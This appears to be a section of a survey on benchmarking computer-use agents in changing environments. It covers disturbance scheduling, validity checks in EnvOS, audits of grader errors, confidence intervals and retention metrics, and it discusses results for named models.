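| Program inside a virtual machine (OSWorld-Noisy) | A scheduled step in the run | The starting state, the disturbance and its timing | Changes to the task's facts, and many web tasks |
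| Message to a self-hosted website (OSWorld 2.0) | The test software, while the agent works | The accounts, messages and website code | The variety of real websites |
| Record altered after the agent has opened it (EnvOS) | The agent's own page requests | The old value, the new value and the point of change | Natural timing |

Self-hosted websites take the most work to build, but they let test designers change the facts of a task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, each imitation site keeps its data in a file, which the test software loads before the run and reads when the agent finishes. Most of the sites have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail, so that an agent doesn't end up on the real service after closing a tab. Agents can still search the open web, so the environment is not fully isolated.

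Repeatability also depends on the benchmark's own software staying the same. XLANG Lab lists the exact versions of the tasks, websites, test code and virtual machine images in each release of OSWorld 2.0. A correction produces a new release, and the lab advises comparing scores only within one release. Kadu and colleagues go further with EnvOS, which blocks a run from starting if any registered file has changed.

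### One run on OSWorld-Noisy

An evaluator can schedule disturbances, as in OSWorld-Noisy, the version of OSWorld with a simulated second user. Zhou and colleagues wrote 153 small programs that each cause one disturbance. Of these, 45 imitate a person working in another application, 99 produce interruptions such as notifications and dialogs, and nine interfere with the agent's own window, for instance by moving it. The researchers reserved 24 programs for the final test and made the other 129 available for training.

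Suppose the task is to edit a spreadsheet and the disturbance is a person taking notes. The run goes like this:

1. Before any agent is tested, the software assigns the task one of the 24 reserved programs and a step at which to start it. It saves this schedule.
2. The software resets the virtual machine and opens the spreadsheet. The first few steps are always free of disturbances.
3. At the scheduled step, the software runs a command inside the virtual machine. A text editor opens in front of the spreadsheet and a short note appears in it.
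4. The agent takes its next screenshot. If it notices the editor, it can click on the spreadsheet and carry on. If it types without looking, the text may end up in the note.
5. The run ends when the agent stops or has taken 15 steps. OSWorld's original script then grades the spreadsheet as if nothing had happened.

Every model gets the same disturbance at the same step in all eight of its attempts at the task. The schedule always leaves enough steps for the agent to recover.

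With 24 programs reserved for the test, a model can't have practiced the exact disturbances it will face. But those programs come from the same collection as the training ones, so a good result is weak evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar kinds of disturbance.

To keep OSWorld-Noisy repeatable, Zhou and colleagues also left out some of the most changeable tasks. They dropped 55 tasks that needed restricted websites and 13 whose graders gave inconsistent results after a reset. They kept only 16 of the 46 Chrome tasks, but every task in GIMP and in LibreOffice's spreadsheet program.

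### Why give every agent the same schedule?

If each agent got its own random disturbances, one might do better just because it drew milder ones. Giving every agent the same schedule of disturbances removes this kind of luck. Statisticians call this technique common random numbers.

A made-up example shows how much it helps. Two equally good agents attempt 300 tasks. On each task, a coin flip decides between a mild disturbance, which leaves either agent a 60% chance of success, and a severe one, which leaves a 20% chance. The agents' scores should be equal, but chance will make them differ. The table gives the standard deviation of the difference between their scores.

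| Attempts per task | Separate schedules | Shared schedule |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.0 points | 3.7 points |
| Eight, averaged | 2.1 points | 1.3 points |

With one attempt per task, giving the agents the same disturbance schedule barely reduces error, because most of the random variation comes from the agents' own inconsistency. Averaging eight attempts reduces that variation but not the effect of an unlucky schedule, so sharing the schedule then removes more than a third of the remaining error. An evaluator who runs only one attempt per task should therefore prioritize adding attempts over matching disturbances.

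Zhou and colleagues use a different rule in training, where the number of disturbances in a task depends on how often the model solves it. A task the model solves less than 10% of the time gets none, and one it solves at least half the time gets three to five. This makes sense for training, but in a test it would penalize the better agents.

### Should the change wait for the agent?

The same schedule of disturbances can affect two agents quite differently. A disturbance at step 8 might interrupt one agent halfway through the task but come after another has finished. This is a concern on OSWorld, where the median task needs only six actions.

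Suppose each task's disturbance is equally likely to come at any step from 3 to 12, and that being disturbed halves any agent's chance of success. An agent that needs six steps is disturbed on 40% of its tasks and has a retention of 0.80. An agent that needs 12 steps is disturbed on all of them and has a retention of 0.50. The faster agent looks much more robust because it often finishes before the disturbance, although both agents handle disturbances equally badly.

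The faster agent's advantage is not an error, because speed also protects agents in real use. But it mixes two quantities:

share of success lost = chance of being disturbed × share of success lost when disturbed

A test that introduces a change at a fixed time measures the product of two chances, the chance that an agent meets the change and the chance that it handles the change once it does. To measure the second chance alone, an evaluator has to make sure that every agent meets the change, or at least record which runs it reached.

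EnvOS makes a changing test repeatable by tying the change to the agent's progress. In the clinic task, opening the booking form triggers the change, and a guard prevents it from happening twice. The change therefore comes between reading and booking, however fast the agent works. The software separately records that the website sent the page and that the screenshot reached the model, since the first doesn't guarantee the second. Neither record shows that the model took in the location.

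With this design, evaluators must decide how to count runs in which the agent never opens the relevant page. Kadu and colleagues counted such runs as failures in the insurance experiment but replaced them in the clinic experiment, because the intended change had not happened. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A meets the change in all ten of its runs and succeeds in five, while agent B never opens the page in five runs, meets the change in the other five and succeeds in four. If runs without the change count as failures, A scores 50% and B scores 40%. If they don't count, A still scores 50% but B scores 80%. The first comparison is better for choosing an agent and the second for studying how agents handle change, so an evaluator should publish both.

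A change tied to progress also can't show how often an agent would meet such a change at work.

Changes at a fixed clock time work best when waiting is part of the task. *SentinelBench* (2026) tests agents that monitor applications and respond when something happens. A fast agent can't finish early, because it has to wait for the event. Each run lasts up to ten minutes, plus a 30-second grace period. The benchmark also includes 20 tasks in which the agent should do nothing, so an agent that always acts will fail them.

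Scheduling changes by clock time brings back some of the variation that evaluators are trying to remove. XLANG Lab found that OSWorld scores could depend on the speed of the machine, and that LibreOffice programs sometimes took a minute to open for the first time. A slow connection to the model could similarly make an agent miss an event it would otherwise have caught. Gaia2 faces this problem too, because its simulated clock advances while the model generates text. Scheduling changes by the number of steps the agent has taken, as OSWorld-Noisy does, avoids the problem, but then an agent that thinks for a minute before each click faces no more disturbances than one that thinks for a second.

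### Changing the software between tasks

Some researchers renew the environment between tasks instead. These tests are easier to repeat because the changes don't depend on what the agent is doing at the time.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) automated the process with ProEvolve, a system described in *The World Won't Stay Still*. It covers an online shop and an airline booking service, which agents operate by calling software tools. ProEvolve represents each service as a graph. The points are pieces of information, such as a customer or order number, and the arrows are tools that lead from one to another. A language model proposes a change to the graph, and the system rewrites the data, tools and tests to match.

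Each series of versions has the same three changes in the same order. The first adds a feature, such as paying in installments. The second adds shortcuts, such as a tool that looks up a customer's past purchases directly. The third removes some tools. Li and colleagues made 200 versions of the shop, including the originals, with 3,000 tasks. They also made 20 versions of the airline service, with 300 tasks. Automated tests found no faults in the tools of 96% of the shop versions and 87% of the airline versions.

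The table shows the average share of steps in a shop task that each model completed.

| Model | Original | Feature added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

Li and colleagues compare every version with the original and conclude that all the models except Gemini did worse after tools were removed. Compared with the version just before the removal, all five did worse, and GPT-5's score fell by 32 points. GPT-5 also made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 on the original, because it kept retrying tools that no longer worked.

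These comparisons isolate particular abilities, such as robustness to lost tools, less cleanly than Li and colleagues say. The last version combines the removal of tools with the other two changes, and every version has its own newly generated tasks, so some of the decline could come from harder tasks. Running the same tasks before and after the removal, wherever they remain possible, would better isolate the effect of losing tools.

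ProEvolve shows how agents cope with a new version of a service, but the tools stay the same throughout each task. Its most relevant result for changing environments is that when Li and colleagues gave agents records of their work on an earlier version, most made fewer tool calls but completed no more of the task, and often less. An agent that relies on an outdated record of which tools work has much the same problem as one that relies on an outdated spending limit.

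*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents work through a series of tasks in each of 18 environments, with 26 scheduled changes along the way. At the ninth task in the cinema environment, for example, some showings disappear and replacements open. At the 17th, some tickets become available only through different checkout channels. Every agent meets these changes at the same point in the series, however fast it works, so the changes are repeatable. An agent that remembers the first eight tasks may be worse off at the ninth than one that remembers nothing, which can't happen on a benchmark that resets everything between tasks. But no showing disappears while the agent is booking it, so the test doesn't cover change during a run.

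### New tasks and votes from users

Other projects update a benchmark by adding tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has more than 1,000 professional tasks, developed with over 250 industry experts, and its organizers add more as they cover new industries. The new tasks make it harder for developers to train on the test and keep the benchmark closer to current work.

Adding tasks to a benchmark can also change an agent's score when the agent itself hasn't changed. If an agent solves 60% of 1,000 tasks and the organizers add 200 harder ones, of which it solves 20%, its score falls to 53%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends version numbers for tasks, environments and graders. Similarly, *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) updates its selection of tasks to follow current demand but releases it as dated snapshots. Neither project's method of renewal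 addresses change during a run, since a new task can still be static.

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has no fixed list of tasks. A user picks one of more than 600 prepared desktops, adds files if needed and types in a task. Two anonymous agents then attempt it at the same time on identical virtual machines. The user watches both recordings and votes for the better agent or declares a tie.

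The votes become ratings through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength and estimates the chance that one beats another. For two agents with ratings E₁ and E₂, the chance that the first wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 led the 12 agents with 1167 points and Operator had 1064, so the rating model predicts that users would prefer Claude's work to Operator's about 64% of the time.

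There is mixed evidence for the "striking ranking reversals" that Wang and colleagues report between the arena and static benchmarks. For the five agents that they rank on both the arena and OSWorld, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.70 and the same agents in first and last place. The best example of a reversal is CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click. It led XLANG Lab's verified results in July 2025 with 60.8%, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. In the arena, users judged 41.8% of CoAct-1's runs correct and 52.0% of Claude's, though CoAct-1 had only 110 votes.

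The arena doesn't introduce changes during a run, so such changes probably have little to do with this reversal. The users' tasks were vaguer and more varied than OSWorld's, and Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 often wrote code for jobs it could have done better by clicking.

Running both agents at once, as the arena does, would be useful in tests on live websites because both would face the same prices, page designs and CAPTCHA rules. This would make the comparison fair but not repeatable. A model released next year would be tested on next year's websites, so the evaluator would need to run the older agents again alongside it.

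## When an agent fails a changing test, is the agent at fault?

A test that changes during a run can go wrong in more ways than a static one. Suppose an agent is marked as having booked a clinic session at its old location. The agent may have missed the change, but it would get the same score if it were not at fault. The change may never have happened, or it may have happened before the agent read the old location, so nothing the agent had read became outdated. The page with the new location may not have reached the agent. The change may have made the task impossible, for example by moving the session to a clinic with no free slots. Or the agent may have booked correctly and the grader made a mistake.

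### How many recorded failures are mistakes?

Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that five existing benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken. None of the five benchmarks changes anything on purpose during a run, so this is the error rate without added perturbations.

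| Benchmark | Failures audited | Grader wrong | Task broken | Unclear | Share marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

One OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next. On WebArena, an agent correctly identified the five posts that recommended a single book, but the grader marked its answer wrong.

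Deciding who was at fault takes judgment. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each labeled all 150 runs, and two groups of people labeled 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed. On those 104, labelers considered between 7.7% (Claude) and 20.2% (one of the human groups) of the grader's verdicts wrong. Without screenshots, the two models found only eight and six grader errors, down from 14 and 10.

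The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how often graders pass bad work, as OSWorld's lax zoom script does. The 15.3% also shouldn't be applied to today's leading agents, because tasks that are broken for everyone make up a larger share of a better agent's failures, so those failures reveal less about the agent. If four tasks out of 100 were broken, they would make up 7% of the failures of an agent that fails 60 tasks, but 29% of the failures of an agent that fails 14.

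Most of the failures were still the agent's fault. Dong and colleagues attributed 122 failures to the agent, and 36 of those came from repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results."

### Which mistakes distort retention?

Some of these errors cancel out when an evaluator compares an agent's scores with and without perturbations. Suppose the agent really completes 80% of the tasks without perturbations and 60% with them.

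| Fault in the test | Clean score | Perturbed score | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Grader rejects 10% of correct work | 72% | 54% | 0.75 |
| Grader accepts 10% of failed work | 82% | 64% | 0.78 |
| The change makes 10% of tasks impossible | 80% | 54% | 0.68 |

A grader that is equally strict on the static and changed tests lowers both scores by the same factor, so retention, the ratio of the two scores, stays the same. A lenient grader makes the agent look a little more robust than it is. A fault in the change affects only the perturbed score, so its whole effect is wrongly attributed to the agent. An evaluator who adds changes to a well-tested static benchmark therefore still has to test the changes.

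### Checking the change before a run

Kadu and colleagues built such tests into EnvOS, the system behind the clinic and insurance tasks. Before any model attempts a task, EnvOS checks five things:

- The change happens once, after the website has sent the old value, and alters only the intended record.
- Any page that is supposed to show the new value really does.
- A script that does everything right can complete the task. EnvOS repeats this check on every generated booking or claim, because a sound template can still produce an impossible case.
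- Scripts with a known weakness fail. For example, a script that relies on the confirmation page for the new value must fail when that page doesn't show it.
- The grader rejects records that the researchers have deliberately corrupted and accepts sound ones.

Each check ends in a pass, a violation or a "monitor error," which means the software couldn't determine whether there was a violation. A monitor error blocks the task, as a violation does.

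These checks led Kadu and colleagues to cancel one experiment before running a model. They had planned a version of the insurance task in which agents would work from screenshots alone, but in 18 of 144 page checks the page didn't fit in the window, and 4 of 404 values were unreadable in the image. If they had gone ahead, an agent that never saw the new limit could have looked like an agent that ignored it.

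A pass covers only the sequences of actions that the scripts try. A model may do something else, so each real run needs its own check.

### Checking the verdict afterwards

EnvOS checks whether a run was valid before judging whether the agent succeeded. A run is invalid if the model's provider rejected the request, the change came at the wrong moment, or the agent never received a screenshot it was supposed to get. A run that reaches the step limit is valid and counts as a failure.

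An agent's score can depend on whether the software checks for validity or success first. Suppose four of 20 runs are invalid, and the agent succeeded in two of those four. It also succeeded in eight of the 16 valid runs, so its score should be 50%. Software that checks for success first will keep the two invalid successes and discard the two invalid failures, for a score of 10 out of 18, or 56%. Earlier versions of EnvOS checked in this order. Kadu and colleagues reviewed 53 successes from that period and found nine that a validity check would have discarded under at least one version of their rules.

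Separate programs then recompute the verdicts from the saved records. One repeats the grading, and another repeats the decision about whether each attempt was valid. In the clinic experiment, the first agreed with the original grader on all 51 runs that counted, and the second agreed with the original validity decisions on all 53 attempts. These checks protect well against a mistake in one program, but less well against a shared misunderstanding, because the same team wrote all the programs and they read the same records. The clinic regrading also assumes, without checking, that the appointment fits the patient's calendar.

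The extra work is worthwhile because the team made mistakes of its own. Checks and audits found 11 defects during development, seven of them in code that had already been used to judge model runs.

### How often does the checking fail?

Kadu and colleagues also tested the checkers by altering saved records and counting how many of these EnvOS accepted as clean. The table shows two of these tests. In one, GPT-6 described the cases after seeing only the rules and the record format, and the EnvOS team turned its descriptions into files. In the other, a Gemini agent designed the cases and wrote the program to produce them, and the team ran that program without reading it.

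| | GPT-6's cases | Gemini's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted records | 26 | 39 |
| Caught by EnvOS | 24 | 25 |
| Accepted as clean by EnvOS | 0 | 12 |
| Accepted as clean by simple log checks | 19 | 30 |
| Sound records that EnvOS rejected | 0 of 10 | 3 of 16 |

EnvOS crashed on two of GPT-6's cases because a required file was missing, so it gave no verdict on them.

Gemini's cases are the harder test and probably the more informative one, since the EnvOS team was not involved in making them. EnvOS caught 25 of the 39, while the simple log checks caught four. But the team disputes 19 of Gemini's expected verdicts, so some of the apparent misses may be mistakes in the cases. All of Gemini's cases came from two original records, one for each kind of task.

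Much of EnvOS's advantage comes from checking more things. In a third test, which the team built itself, EnvOS and a 143-line script each caught 11 of the 12 clinic corruptions that the script was designed to look for. On insurance claims, EnvOS caught 10 of 12 and a similar script caught six. An evaluator with little time could catch many corruptions with a short script, as long as the script also checked what the agent was shown.

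In that third test, EnvOS missed one corruption that is very relevant to stale information. The insurance limit had changed in the database, but every policy page the website sent afterwards still showed the old limit. In a real run with this fault, an agent could reread the policy repeatedly and still approve the wrong amount. The check before a run would catch the fault if it was already present, but the check after the run looked only at pages sent up to the moment of the change.

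Missing about a third of faulty records is tolerable if faults are rare. If 3% of runs were faulty, about 1% of all runs would have undetected faults, far too few to explain why Claude Opus 5 failed all 16 clinic runs in which it had no extra help. A fault that affected every run could explain such a result, so checks before a run matter more here than checks after it.

### What can 16 runs show?

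Even with a perfect grader, 16 runs are a small sample. An agent that fails all of them might still succeed one time in ten.

Let p be the agent's true success rate and p̂ the share of n runs in which it succeeded. Over many repetitions of the n runs, p̂ varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), known as the standard error. The textbook 95% interval estimates the standard error by replacing the unknown p with p̂, and extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of p̂. With 0 successes in 16 runs, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though an agent that can succeed may still fail 16 times in a row. With 15 successes, the interval extends to 106%.

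The Wilson interval avoids both problems by leaving p in the formula. It contains every value of p that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed result:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p)/n, where z = 1.96

For 0 out of 16, p̂ is zero, so the upper limit satisfies p² = z² × p(1 − p)/n. Dividing both sides by p and rearranging gives

p = z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/19.84 = 0.194

The interval is therefore 0% to about 19%. For other results, solving the quadratic equation gives the two limits:

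(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 15 successes out of 16, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.9375 + 0.1200 ± 0.1688)/1.2401, or about 72% to 99%. Opus 5's interval when the confirmation page showed nothing extra is more than 50 percentage points away from its interval when the page showed the current location. WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24 failures, which by the same formula is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14%.

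The choice of confidence interval matters most when there are few attempts. D'Oro and colleagues simulated agents with success rates like those they had measured on DigiWorld. With three attempts per configuration, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval.

### Why repeating the same tasks isn't enough

A Wilson interval treats every run as an independent draw from the same pool. Benchmark runs usually aren't independent, because an agent that can't use an app's search box will fail every task that needs it.

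Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, and that it always solves ten of them and never solves the other ten. Its score is 50%, and another 400 attempts at the same tasks would give exactly 50% again. But the evaluator could have written 20 other tasks of the same kind, and by chance the agent might have been able to do 8 or 13 of them. Across such sets of tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of about 11 points. In general, when the tasks are a random sample,

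variance of the score = (variance between tasks)/(number of tasks) + (average variance between attempts)/(number of tasks × attempts per task)

More attempts per task shrink only the second term. Running each task seven times instead of once makes the score on those tasks more precise, but it doesn't reduce the random error from choosing those tasks.

Evaluators often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw results at random, with replacement, from the ones they have, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the interval. If they redraw only the attempts, they treat the tasks as fixed and leave out the first term. In the example, every recalculated score would then be 50%, so the interval would have zero width.

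D'Oro and colleagues therefore resample at several levels. Within each app, their method redraws the task templates, then the details, data, themes and starting screens, and then the attempts. It keeps the 15 apps fixed because the researchers chose them deliberately. In a simulation based on DigiWorld, they counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true score.

| What the method redraws | Intervals containing the true score |
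|---|---|
| Attempts only | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and task templates | 95% |

An interval calculated from repeated attempts alone is fine for judging whether an agent would get a similar score on the same list of tasks tomorrow. But a company usually wants to know how the agent will do on work that isn't on the list, and the interval is far too narrow for that.

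D'Oro and colleagues also estimated how much performance someone would lose through overconfidence when choosing between Claude and Gemini separately for each DigiWorld app. They multiplied the chance of picking the worse model by the performance gap between the two. The total loss was 9.8% with textbook intervals and 6.0% with their method, which left three apps undecided because there was too little evidence.

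### Average, worst case or retention?

An evaluator who has good data still has to decide which number to report. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, gives formulas for two of the options. Suppose there are N tasks and M perturbations, and s(i, m) is 1 if the agent solves task i under perturbation m and 0 if it doesn't. Then

average success = (1/NM) × (sum of s(i, m) over all tasks and perturbations)

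worst-case success = (1/N) × (sum over tasks of the smallest s(i, m))

A task counts toward worst-case success only if the agent solves it under every perturbation. The third option is retention. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of 382 professional tasks, uses a strict version that divides the lowest score under any type of fault by the clean score.

Here are two invented agents, each tested on 100 tasks.

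| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 80% | 10% |
| With pop-ups | 72% | 10% |
| With network errors | 64% | 9% |
| With changed records | 40% | 8% |
| Average success | 58.7% | 9.0% |
| Worst-case success | 35% | 7% |
| Retention, average | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Retention, worst perturbation | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The weak agent has higher retention by either calculation, partly because it can do only the easiest tasks, which are the least exposed to change. The strong agent still completes five times as many tasks, even when records change.

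Comparing results task by task doesn't remove this problem. Chen and colleagues argue that D-GARA's robust success rate, which counts only the tasks an agent solved without interruption, allows a fair comparison between agents of different ability. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, uses the same formula but warns that each agent's rate covers a different set of tasks, so readers should look at the success rate too. The warning is right, because the strong agent's rate would cover 80 tasks, many of them hard, while the weak agent's would cover only ten.

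Worst-case success has a different flaw, because ordinary inconsistency lowers it. If an agent solves every task 90% of the time, whatever the perturbation, and attempts a task once under each of 12 perturbations, it has only a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of passing all 12. The evaluator would need several attempts per perturbation to tell fragility from chance.

Average success is the most useful of these numbers for choosing an agent, if the perturbations are about as common in the test as they are in actual use. Worst-case success is better when a single failure would do a lot of damage. Retention is mainly useful for finding what an agent handles badly.

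### Where the capped ratio comes from

Some researchers also cap retention at 1. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, list three capped ratios and credit them to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The ratios cover tool failures, changes in data formats, and reworded instructions. Each has the form

min(perturbed score / clean score, 1)

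The cap keeps the ratio between 0 and 1 so that it can be averaged with other measures, but it hides improvements. An agent whose score rises from 40% to 52% under a perturbation gets a ratio of 1, the same as an agent that stays at 40%. An evaluator might therefore not notice, for example, that a new data format is easier to read than the old one.

The cap also makes random variation look like fragility. If a perturbation has no real effect on an agent, the measured ratio will still vary by chance, and may be 1.1 in one run and 0.9 in another. These average 1 without the cap, but the cap lowers the 1.1 to 1, so the average falls to 0.95 and the agent looks slightly fragile.

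Rabanser and colleagues used these ratios in a larger study of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research and web tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The study measured consistency across five attempts, robustness, safety, and predictability, which is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.

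Most models scored near the maximum on tool failures and format changes. These perturbations were much milder than those that led to large losses elsewhere, such as GPT-4o's fall from 42% to 2% when web pages failed to load. Tools failed with a probability of 20%, the format changes altered things like field names and date formats, and no fact became false after an agent had read it. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents encounter in practice. Rewording the instructions separated the models more clearly, which is odd because a reworded request seems easier to handle than a broken tool.

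The main finding is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and two of the three robustness ratios had little room to rise, so its slow growth is weak evidence about whether agents are getting better at handling change.

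The consistency measure also favors weak agents. For each task it is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. An agent that fails a task all five times scores a perfect 1. If its successor solves the task three times out of five, the score drops to 0.04, although most users would prefer the successor. Some of the missing progress may therefore be due to models beginning to solve tasks they used to fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, which fits this explanation. They suggest instead that large models vary more because they know more ways to do a task.

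To check how grading errors affect these measures, Rabanser and colleagues also compared results with and without the 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in which an earlier review had found errors. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and made agents look better at judging their own work, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Robustness didn't reliably improve, as one would expect if the errors affected the clean and perturbed scores about equally.

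Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring because a good enough agent is automatically reliable only when its accuracy is near 100%. Below that, two agents with the same score can fail in very different ways. If one always fails the same ten tasks out of 100, a company can give those ten to a person, but if the other fails a different ten each time, someone has to check all 100.
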